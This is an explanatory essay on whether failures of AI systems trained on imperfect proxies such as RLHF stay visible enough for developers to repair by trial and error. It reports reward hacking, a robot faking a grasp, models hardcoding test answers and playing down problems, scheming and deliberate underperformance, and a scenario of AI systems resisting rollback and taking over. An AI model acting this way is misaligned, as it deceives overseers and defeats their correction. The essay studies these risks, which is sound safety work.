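# Whether failures of AI systems trained on imperfect measures stay visible enough to be repaired by trial and error

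## Proxies, the ways they fail, and what repair by trial and error requires

Developers train AI systems on measures of success that only approximate what people want. A chatbot learns from ratings of its answers, and a coding system learns from whether its programs pass tests. Training pushes a system toward whatever scores well, so it can score well without producing a good result when the two differ. Engineers in most fields handle such problems by trial and error, building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. AI safety researchers disagree about how far that method will work for AI. Some expect the failures to be visible, so that developers can repair them one after another unless an AI system hides them on purpose. Others expect that training on what people observe will remove the failures people observe and leave the rest, even if nothing intends to hide them.

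### Targets and proxies

The target is what people want from a system. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the target, which people use to train, select or reward the system. In a well-documented case from medicine, the proxy improved but the target got worse. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these beats are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. Suppressing them therefore looked like a good proxy for keeping patients alive. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, giving some a drug and others a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more of the patients taking them died. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reported the final count for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755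 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives several practical reasons why proxies fall short of their targets. People have to build the measure with limited time and resources, and use it before the long-term results are in. An exam has room for only so many questions. A journal editor would like to know whether a study will replicate, but must accept or reject it before anyone has tried.

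In AI, the best-known proxy comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, fitted so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually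 with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. The reward model therefore stands in for the raters, and the raters, working in a controlled setting, stand in for the people who will use the product.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes such training as raising the expected value of a proxy reward *r*_P in the hope that the expected value of the ground-truth reward *r*_G, which captures the real objective, rises with it. For a while it often does. Lambert describes how the reward model's score then tends to keep climbing while quality, as judged by people or separate tests, peaks and falls. He distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized model does get better at scoring well on the reward model, even on new prompts, but that score never quite matched the real objective.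 According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the decline in quality is a particular danger when the reward model has learned from few human comparisons.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a language model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists two other sources of reward: fixed rules that check an answer's format and correctness, and a language model acting as judge. Both are also proxies. A rule that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem is far more exact than a rater's impression, but it doesn't check the reasoning behind the answer.

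### Four ways a proxy can fail

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Garrabrant argued in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that "Goodhart's law" covers at least four different mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple formal models of them. In the paper's basic setup, a decision-maker cares about a goal *G* (the target) but can observe only a metric *M* (the proxy), and keeps the options for which *M* exceeds some threshold. Garrabrant's running example is height as a proxy for basketball skill.

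Regressional failure comes from noise. If *M* equals *G* plus a random error, the options with the highest *M* score well partly because they are good and partly because the error happened to favor them. If the target and the error are both normally distributed with the same spread, an option that scores ten points above average will be, on average, only five points better than average. Height does help in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties is probably a worse player than the best player, whose height Garrabrant gives as 6′3″. Every inexact metric has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four failures because the option with the highest score is still the best bet.

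Extremal failure appears when optimization pushes into a region where the relation between proxy and target no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. People may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, or the relation itself may change past some point, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Either way, checks on ordinary cases will not reveal the problem.

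Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not work through the target, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller. The heart drugs fit this category best, because the extra beats were associated with danger but removing them did not remove it. The intervention itself can also change the relation between proxy and target. For example, enough windmills built where the wind is strong will slow the wind.

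Adversarial failure happens when an agent with different goals creates or exploits a gap between the measure and what it is meant to track. For example, some aspiring basketball professionals lie about their height. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Garrabrant also includes an AI that does what people want during training only because it cannot yet take over. This is an example of scheming, which means behaving well during training or testing as a strategy for gaining power later.

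The regressional, extremal and causal kinds are blind proxy failures, meaning that optimization creates a gap between the proxy and the goal without any agent intending it. They are also called non-adversarial Goodhart.

Blind and adversarial failures are not cleanly separate. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objected that the adversarial kind concerns agents while the other kinds concern statistics, and that the adversarial category is very broad. It also questioned whether the regressional kind belongs on the list, because a noisy measure that keeps its old relation to the target has not become a worse measure. Manheim replied that failures among several agents are fundamentally the single-agent kinds, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. If he is right, an adversary uses much the same gaps between measure and target that blind optimization finds by accident,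 and the two cases differ in whether anything is working to keep those gaps open and hidden.

RLHF is hard to classify under this distinction. Training rewards a model for high scores much as the bounty rewarded people for dead cobras, and anyone who regards the model as an agent with aims of its own could group its failures with the cobra case. But training can also make a model flatter its raters simply because flattering answers scored well. That failure is blind as long as nothing in the system aims to exploit the gap between the score and what it is meant to measure.

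Some blind failures are harder to catch than others. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim argues that careful people should be able to avoid regressional and extremal mistakes by limiting how hard a system optimizes and checking its results externally before it enters unfamiliar conditions. He worries more about causal mistakes. He expects them to appear once systems are in full use, because designers specify test environments well but the outside world has many connections that nobody specified. In the discussion below the post, he imagines an AI that is asked for a glass of water and, knowing that water comes in two forms, mixes ordinary and heavy water in equal parts. The person who asked does not know the difference, and the harm takes months to show. The example shows that a failure can stay hidden for a long time without anyone concealing it, though Manheim called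 his conclusions provisional and supports them with argument and analogy, not experiments.

### What the repair loop needs

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, describes the normal method of engineering as trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and repeating until the thing works. He grants that this loop works well in most technical fields, and that AI developers can probably fix the problems they can see. But the loop can repair a given failure only if five conditions hold.

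1. The failure occurs before it does irreversible harm. A fault that first appears as a catastrophe teaches nothing in time.
2. Someone observes it, through at least one observation channel: ratings, tests, user complaints, later outcomes.
3. Someone finds the cause. A chatbot that hedges, flatters or refuses harmless requests could owe the habit to the raters, to the reward model or to the final training step, and Lambert calls it an open research question which errors in training produce which of these faults.
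4. The repair removes the failure. Retraining may instead teach the system to behave well only in the places where developers look.
5. Enough time remains for another round, since first repairs are often incomplete. A method that would succeed on the tenth attempt is no help to someone who has time for four.

Repair requires all five conditions to hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, trial and error would repair only about 59% of failures. In practice the conditions are not independent, because a developer who sees a failure early also has longer to find its cause. The figure therefore only illustrates how far the combined probability can fall below the individual ones.

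The investigators in the heart trial found and corrected the error, but only after patients had died because of it. They could stop the two drugs because they had a placebo group for comparison. A doctor who saw only treated patients would have seen extra beats disappear and some patients die, but would have had no sign that the drugs caused the deaths, since some people who have had heart attacks die anyway.

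RLHF can include a small repair loop. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers can collect new human ratings of the updated model's answers and use them to refine the reward model. This corrects the reward model where it misjudged what raters would prefer. It does much less to correct the raters' own mistakes, because the new ratings come from the same kind of judgment as the old ones.

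### Three senses of "visible"

People who ask whether a failure is visible can mean three different things, and the dispute often depends on people switching from one meaning to another without saying so.

Proxy failures mostly do not show up in the measure that someone is optimizing. The patients' heart traces looked better on the drugs, and the reward model's score rises while the answers get worse.

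A proxy's failure may be visible in some other measure that people actually use, as it was in the deaths in the trial. Lambert's book gives the example of a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other, which exposed a gap that the first model could not show. Garrabrant had stated that this method works only if the second proxy's errors are independent of the first's. Both of Bai's reward models learned from the same pool of human preferences, so a mistake that the raters shared could have passed into both.

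Or a failure may be visible only in principle, to a judge who knows more or has more time. An expert who checks every source will find the false claim that a hurried rater let through. Someone who fully understood how the two drugs act on a damaged heart could have predicted the deaths before any patient took them.

Trial and error can repair a failure only if the failure shows up in some measure in use and somebody looks at that measure and acts. The fact that an expert could have caught an error does not establish that developers will repair it, since they may never have asked an expert. A fault that the reward model misses may still be visible, because customers may be complaining about it every day. Repair therefore depends largely on which other measures exist, how independent they are of the one used in training, and how soon they reveal a failure.

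Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that repair by trial and error is at risk when a capable system deliberately hides its failures. They disagree about failures that the system does not hide deliberately, and they take three main positions.

On one view, blind failures are visible and repairable. Nothing actively hides them, so they show up in tests, complaints or outcomes, and developers have good reason to fix them.

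Wentworth holds the opposing view, that optimization hides these failures. Training on human judgments removes the faults people notice and favours the ones they overlook, so a system can look better after each round while its remaining faults become harder to find.

On the graded view, the visibility of failures is a matter of degree. The same training repairs some failures and hides others, and the proportions depend on how hard developers optimize, how good their evaluators are, and how many independent ways of observing the system they keep.

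## The case that unintended failures show themselves and can be repaired

The hopeful view of unintended failures rests on the difference between a mistake and a deception. An auditor who checks enough pages will probably find an honest accounting error because nobody is trying to hide it, whereas an embezzler studies the auditor and hides the missing money where the auditor will not look. People who defend the view usually state only parts of it, but its strongest version has three premises.

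1. A blind process does not adapt to the observer. Its errors fall where people look as well as where they do not.
2. People have reasons to look. Customers complain about products that fail them, engineers want their systems to work, and testers earn their pay by finding faults.
3. A repair stays in place, because nothing is trying to undo it.

If all of this holds, repeated testing and repair leave fewer and fewer serious failures, and most of the remaining danger comes from AI systems that hide their faults on purpose.

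Wide use makes the argument stronger. Suppose a chatbot makes an error in one conversation out of 10,000, and one in 100 users who encounter it report it. At a million conversations a day, the error occurs 100 times and the developer gets about one report a day, which is more than a small team of testers could expect to produce. But if no users can recognize the error, the developer gets no reports however many people use the product.

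### Early failures that people could see

The best-known early failures of AI training were easy to see. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn reward. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The system found a lagoon where the boat could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but it scored 20 percent more, on average, than human players.

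Anyone who watched the boat could see that something had gone wrong, even though it scored well. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect racing ability. Clark and Amodei suggested several repairs, such as having the system imitate human players, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They did not report testing these ideas.

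*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases in which a system satisfied the literal wording of its objective without doing what its designers intended. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

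Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures through variation and selection, a process without foresight, have similar stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many of them. In some, evolution revealed unknown software or hardware bugs by exploiting them, which the collection calls "unintended debugging".

These cases support the hopeful view less than they seem to. All 60 are failures that someone noticed, so we can't tell from them how many went unnoticed. The tasks were also simple enough for an onlooker to know what success should look like. Krakovna and colleagues themselves considered the problem "far from solved". They expected it to get harder, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

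The Lego case also shows a weakness in the premise about lasting repairs. A better reward would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Once designers add these conditions, they stay in the reward. But the next round of training searches the new rules as thoroughly as the last round searched the old ones, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a condition is easy to leave out. The system can therefore still fail in a new way, even if the earlier repair lasts.

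### Selection without intent can fool an observer

An early case counts against the first premise. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that learned from people's judgments of its behavior. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This didn't require an intention to deceive, because training reinforced whatever people approved of, and they approved of a position that looked like a grasp. The researchers noticed the problem and dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

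In an older example from farming, people who weed a field by hand pull out the plants that look like weeds, so the weeds that look like the crop survive and set seed, without any awareness that people are looking for them. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives the example of false flax, which has come to resemble cultivated flax in appearance, seed size and the time it takes to mature. Some barnyard grass now looks like rice.

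The first premise therefore needs a correction, because a blind process can adapt to an observer whose judgment decides what survives, but not to anyone else. The boat went in circles in plain view of people who had played no part in rewarding it. The robot hand was rewarded by the people who judged it, and it failed exactly where they could not see. A second camera would probably have exposed the hand's failure at once, provided nobody had used its pictures in training.

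How much this weakens the hopeful view depends on whether training leaves hidden faults alone or favors them. Suppose it leaves them alone, and a model starts with 100 faults, 50 of which its observers can recognize. They remove 45 of those. Of the 55 faults left, 50 are ones they cannot recognize, so the hidden share has risen from 50% to 91%. The observers would now find only five faults and might conclude that the number of faults had fallen by 90%, when it had fallen by 45%. The system would still be better than before, with no more hidden faults than it started with.

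The weeds are a worse case because the mimics can spread into the ground that weeders clear. Something similar happens in training when a hidden fault earns a higher score than doing the task properly, as it did for the robot hand. The absence of intent does not rule this out, nor does it show how often training rewards a hidden fault rather than merely failing to remove it.

### Honest tests for reward-seekers

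In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why deliberate hiding deserves separate treatment, comparing schemers with several other kinds of misaligned model. The most relevant here is the reward-seeker, which aims for a high score on the current episode, the stretch of work that training scores as a unit. A schemer may also pursue a high score, but as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for a somewhat-better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and learns long real-world tasks through RLHF and similar basic methods.

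Carlsmith expects that a reward-seeker would take control of the process that assigns its reward if it got the chance. But developers can expose such a model with what he calls an "honest test", an idea he credits to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. They put the model in a situation where bad behavior really will earn reward, give it good evidence of this, and watch what it does. For example, they might let it alter every part of the system that calculates its reward, or reward it for being dishonest.

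Developers can set a trap for a model by tricking it into thinking that it can misbehave unseen. A sufficiently advanced model might recognize the trap. It could even behave well until it saw something that people could not have faked, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. An honest test has no trick to recognize, but developers who have deceived the model elsewhere may have trouble getting it to believe them.

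The test works on a reward-seeker because only the current episode matters to it. If bad behavior earns more reward than good behavior, and the model knows this, it behaves badly. A schemer also weighs the power it hopes to gain later. Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simple one captures his reasoning. Let *R* be the value to the schemer of what the developers offer now, *V* the value of the later power, and *p* the chance of gaining that power if it keeps its aims hidden. If revealing its aims would end that chance, the schemer reveals them only when *R* > *pV*. When the later power is worth a hundred times the present offer, any chance above 1% is enough for the schemer to keep its aims hidden.

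The developers also don't know what a schemer wants. Carlsmith imagines giving a model free use of a secure computing cluster to see what it does there. The model might have no interest in anything it could make on the cluster, or it might prefer to wait for a chance to do more elsewhere.

Some misaligned models may not pursue reward at all, and these should be even easier to catch. Carlsmith's example is a model that has learned to follow its curiosity during an episode, even when this means being harmful or dishonest. Given the opportunity, it would act this way even if it knew it would lose reward, because it has no reason to protect its score or its future.

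Developers can also use reward-seekers to find faults that need repair. Carlsmith discusses tasks that people cannot do themselves but can check, such as finding a security hole that becomes obvious once someone points it out. A reward-seeker has no reason to hold back on such a task, since success earns the reward, whereas a schemer might fail on purpose to keep the hole open for later use.

### What an honest test cannot find

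The comparison is less comforting for work that is hard to check, which includes much of what people want from AI. Carlsmith contrasts software written by two programmers. One wants to impress a supervisor with no technical knowledge, and writes code with bugs that the supervisor doesn't notice. The other wants to embezzle the company's money. Carlsmith expects reward-seekers mostly to produce the first kind of work, impressive but faulty, whereas schemers might produce both kinds, including safety research designed to fail in ways that help a later takeover. He accepts that "weak supervisors can fail to catch both", but insists that the difference matters.

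That claim about how dangerous the two kinds of work are seems right, but it doesn't show that the impressive but faulty kind is visible. A company can go bankrupt because its accounting software is wrong, even if nobody meant to steal from it. A supervisor facing faulty work of this kind is more likely to survive long enough to learn about the bugs, but has no new way of finding them.

An honest test would not find them either, because it tests for a motive. It could show that a model will cheat when it benefits from cheating, which would be good reason to distrust its programs, but it would not show which of the programs it had already written were wrong. A model that had picked up a false medical belief from its raters, and had no bad motive to reveal, would pass the test and go on giving the same wrong advice.

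Carlsmith concedes that people also have to think of the right tests and be willing to run them, and that covering enough situations may be difficult and expensive. He accepts that a model might behave well throughout training and seek power only later, when it faces unfamiliar conditions or new options. These cases worry him less than scheming does, because such a model would not have been trying to defeat the tests.

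Karnofsky's *3 levels of threat obfuscation* adds that the straightforward version of the test works only if developers actually reward the model for the bad behavior and don't train against it afterward, which they may find hard to accept. If they punish whatever they catch, they may teach the model to look further ahead and avoid audits. Karnofsky still thinks a world of reward-seekers would be much better than a world of schemers, because developers with enough discipline would have a practical way to detect danger. He also reports a rough guess by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 25% chance that deceptive models become a major challenge soon enough for today's researchers to have to deal with it, and another 25% chance that they become one only later.

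Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seekers" as a broader name for models that aim to do well in training and evaluation, and lists "noticeability" among the reasons they are safer than schemers. Most fitness-seekers can get what they want only during the current task, so they cannot wait for a better moment, and many do not care about getting caught afterward. Developers might therefore see them cheat in new ways, or make a brazen grab for reward when a task is going badly.

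According to Redwood Research, current models routinely write programs that return the answers to known test cases, train on data reserved for testing, and play down problems in their work. This supports the prediction that such failures are visible, but it is less encouraging about repair, since the behavior persists even though developers know about it. Redwood Research warns that the evidence may never look bad enough to make developers much more cautious. Developers may also see that a model's motives are wrong without being able to tell whether it is a reward-seeker or a schemer imitating one.

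### Reasons to look, and reasons to doubt a slow disaster

Skeptics have used the second premise to argue against Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems gradually steer society toward whatever is easiest to measure. The LessWrong user grue_slinky raised three objections in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* but did not claim that any was decisive.

According to grue_slinky, people usually try a new method on everything, soon notice where it gives bad answers, and stop using it there. One historical example is the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best solution to problems made up of linear equations and limits, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in the late 1940s. He later used it to plan his own diet and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods,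 and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failed attempts, he settled on a common-sense diet.

The story supports the claim that people notice failures more than the claim that they can repair them. Each correction held, and vinegar never came back, but the optimizer produced another absurdity every time. Dantzig was safe because he could read the menu before he ate anything and could do without the computer. A commenter on the post noted that people could ignore the recommendations of early algorithms, whereas newer systems may act with some independence before anyone realizes what they are doing.

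Another objection, from grue_slinky, was that if the scenario were real, it should show up gradually and well before AI reaches human level. Machine learning was already in wide use at the end of the 2010s, but grue_slinky saw no particular sign of the scenario. Other commenters disagreed, citing unfair classifiers and social media feeds that maximize clicks. The objection was reasonable at the time, but it depended on how little AI systems did then. It also assumes that people would recognize the evidence, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

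The last objection is that there is no clear reason to single out measurability. Machine learning has other limits. For example, it does worse without huge amounts of data, or when a task requires an understanding of cause and effect, and one could tell a story of disaster about any of these limits. But measurability has a special connection to repair. A good measure of the result can reveal a failure caused by too little data, but without such a measure people may not learn that there is anything to fix.

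In the discussion of his essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued to Christiano that organizations suffer for chasing bad measures. A company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and a company that aims only to keep customers in the short term loses them later. Ngo made an exception for organizations whose success depends on someone, such as a politician, who looks only at the easy measures. Christiano replied that long-term profit and survival are themselves easy to measure. On that view, competition will correct failures that hurt the company, but it gives the company much less reason to find failures whose harm falls on other people or never appears in its accounts.

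Ngo also asked why people could not keep working on the problem and replace faulty systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might keep failing, or might run out of time because change was accelerating. He expected techniques for steering AI toward hard-to-measure goals to most likely succeed, and said he was describing what would happen if they did not. So the two disagreed more about how much to rely on repair than about whether it was likely.

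### Choices that make iteration more likely to work

Wentworth concludes that research should concentrate on the worlds where trial and error fails, since most of the danger lies there. One reply is that developers can make trial and error more likely to work by building secure places to test models, improving their tools for looking inside them, and keeping some measurements out of training. Another part of the reply is that science has hardly ever solved a major problem without experiment, so improving trial and error may be a better use of effort than trying to succeed without it.

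One such improvement would be to scrutinize a model more closely the more rounds of repair it has gone through, much as statisticians set a stricter threshold when they run more tests. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If developers change and retest it 20 times without making it any safer, and the results are independent, the chance that some version passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts, so the developers would need a test that an unsafe system passes only 0.25% of the time. The chance of a lucky pass over all 20 attempts would then be below 5%.

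The correction protects against systems passing by luck, but not against faults the test cannot detect. A system with such a fault can pass every time, however strict the threshold.

Another part of the reply is that iteration is hopeless only if every possible way of making it safer fails, which seems unlikely given how many ways researchers have proposed. This is a fair point against despair, but the methods could fail together, because many of them depend on evaluators who can recognize a bad result and developers willing to stop when they see one. Abandoning a model because it failed a reserved test would be expensive, and a developer with competitors close behind would be tempted to retrain it until it passed.

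## The case that optimizing what we observe hides the failures

A developer who retrains a model until it passes a test may have removed its faults or only hidden them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that training hides failures, and he supports this mainly with stories in which trial and error fails even though no AI is scheming.

### Error messages, generators and gunpowder

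Suppose a software executive is worried about errors and starts paying developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on the management dashboard, and fining them for changes that increase it. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to stop the software from reporting errors, so it begins to fail silently. Customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time, because nobody at the company hears about new problems.

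Wentworth considers RLHF the same scheme, with human ratings in place of the dashboard. RLHF does remove some faults, but people repeatedly overlook certain kinds of mistakes, and training favors outputs with those kinds of mistakes. This can happen with a weak model and without any intent to deceive, as it did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment method he knows of that makes problems less visible. He also expects organizations to make the same mistake in other ways, by training until they no longer notice a problem without ever finding its cause.

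He anticipates the objection that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He agrees that large organizations hide problems at every level, often without any employee meaning to, and says that the public tends to find out only after a disaster. In his view, we have survived because people with twentieth-century abilities would have found it hard to wipe out humanity. His argument therefore depends on the size of the disaster. If hidden problems usually come out once they have done enough damage, people can still learn from them as long as they can recover from the damage.

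Another of his stories concerns not knowing what to look for. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that will fit in a garage. The design works, and the person shares it online. But the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, which the model would have revealed if anyone had thought to ask.

This story shows that testing a design for one purpose may reveal nothing about its other uses. It does not show that training on human approval makes failures harder to see, because nothing hid the danger, and the story would work just as well if an honest human engineer had designed the generator. Developers can keep a list of questions to ask about every new design and add to it after each surprise, but the list will cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

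An AI system might suggest the missing questions, but people may not be able to tell whether its suggestions are right. Wentworth gives the example of a medieval lord whose enemy knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees the enemy pile dung on a cloth over a hole, run water through it, and later mix what collects in the hole with coal and brimstone. To him it looks like a strange ritual. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, while another claims that the ritual lets the enemy see the castle's defenses from afar. The lord knows too little to tell which adviser is right, and hearing them debate would not help him much.

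He could make some of the powder and see what happens, but Wentworth points out that he would be mixing explosives in his own backyard, following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. Making a very small batch far from the castle would remove much of the danger, so the example is most convincing for cases where no small, safe trial exists.

Wentworth sees the same difficulty in choosing human experts. People who know nothing about software can't easily tell a good engineer from a bad one. If they can't see that they chose badly, they can't use trial and error to choose better. He also mentions leaded gasoline, whose harm took decades to appear.

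### When repairs stop keeping up

Wentworth's last step comes from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes a gradual loss of control over society. Suppose you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If you want to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, trial and error is not enough, because you can't learn from his vote whether it will help create the society he wants. Christiano similarly contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction with helping them live good lives. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two goals in each pair, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for ones that score well on an easy measure.

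In his scenario, people use this power by giving AI systems proxies for what they care about. Law enforcement, for example, might aim to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer. It eventually does so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and giving people a false sense of security.

For a while, people notice the manipulation and repair it by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. But as the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out the corrections by reasoning, so they have to find them by trial and error too. That requires another measure of success. For example, a city might discover that its police are gaming a safety survey and ask an AI system to design a better one. If the city judges the new survey by whether residents trust it, the system can succeed by making the survey seem trustworthy, whether or not it measures safety accurately.

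Later, the systems that pursue these measures resist large-scale attempts to change them. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that people would eventually be unable to "roll back those changes" because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would not want them to. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. There may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

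Less has to be hidden in this scenario than in Wentworth's argument. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives reasons why society might get stuck in it, and several apply even if some people see the problem clearly. A police chief may know that a crime-prediction system is unfair but keep it because dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime rate. Companies that profit from such systems may lobby against regulation. Society may also come to depend on the systems, or the systems may oppose any change.

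Clarke's other answer does concern visibility. Because the AI systems pursue easy measures, those measures will mostly improve, and people will have real reasons to disagree about whether life is getting worse. He notes that humans who tamper with measurements tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, a system police use to track crime statistics. He thought machine-learning systems might be harder to catch because people find them hard to interpret. In the discussion below his post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to interpret than human minds, though a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to interpret than the institution. Clarke accepted much of this.

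Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted the world would stay in Christiano's intermediate state for long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the earlier damage.

### The simplest version in numbers

A simple equation captures how selection can widen a gap that nobody sees. Let the observed score of an output be

M = V + E,

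where V is its true value and E is the amount by which it looks better than it is. The evaluator sees only M. Suppose that V and E vary independently from one output to another, that both follow a normal distribution, and that their standard deviations, which measure how widely they vary, are σ_V and σ_E. If selection raises M by *m* points, then on average

- V rises by *m* × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²), and
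- E rises by *m* × σ_E² / (σ_V² + σ_E²).

High scores come mostly from whichever part varies more. If the standard deviations are 10 for the true value V and 5 for the hidden error E, their squares are 100 and 25, so V supplies four-fifths of any increase. Keeping the best of about 17 outputs would raise the score by roughly 20 points, 16 from V and 4 from E. If both standard deviations are 10, a 20-point rise consists of 10 points of each, but the evaluator sees the same 20-point rise.

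This is the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and it supports only part of Wentworth's case. He is right that the gap grows, since a 40-point rise would double it. But true value doubles too, so the error stays the same fraction of the increase.

Selecting for higher scores lowers true value, V, only if V and the error in the score, E, have a correlation more negative than −σ_V/σ_E. Suppose that outputs vary more in polish than in substance, so that E has a standard deviation of 10 and V only 5, which puts the threshold at −0.5. If polish usually comes at the expense of substance, with a correlation of −0.6, a 20-point rise in the score comes with a fall of about 1.5 points in true value and a rise of about 21.5 points in hidden error. When true value varies more than error does, even a perfect negative correlation cannot make V fall. Good evaluators therefore help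 prevent selection from lowering true value, as well as reducing the gap between the score and true value.

### When measured and unmeasured things compete

Polish and substance often compete, because time spent making a product look finished can't be spent finishing it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. In the model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so past some point, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot works to raise a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the person can't predict anything else about its behavior.

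Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

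Suppose revenue and engagement quality each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (the proxy) | Diversity and well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Best total | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the system raises the total, because users start with plenty of diversity and little worthwhile engagement. The total peaks when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the system keeps raising it until diversity and well-being are gone, and the total ends up lower than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

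They prove that if the process settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and get a better score. They also show, roughly, that if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or terrible, and if some unmeasured attribute can fall low enough, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. This holds whatever method the robot uses to optimize.

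The model shows how unmeasured things get worse, but nothing in it hides the loss. In fact, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repair can work if the person checks the world at regular intervals and then changes the proxy or switches the robot off. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in utility from raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

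where U is utility, C measures the use of resources and s_i is the level of the attribute. The person should put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy. In the table's starting state, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy. At the best total, all four have a sensitivity of 0.1, and it is time to stop.

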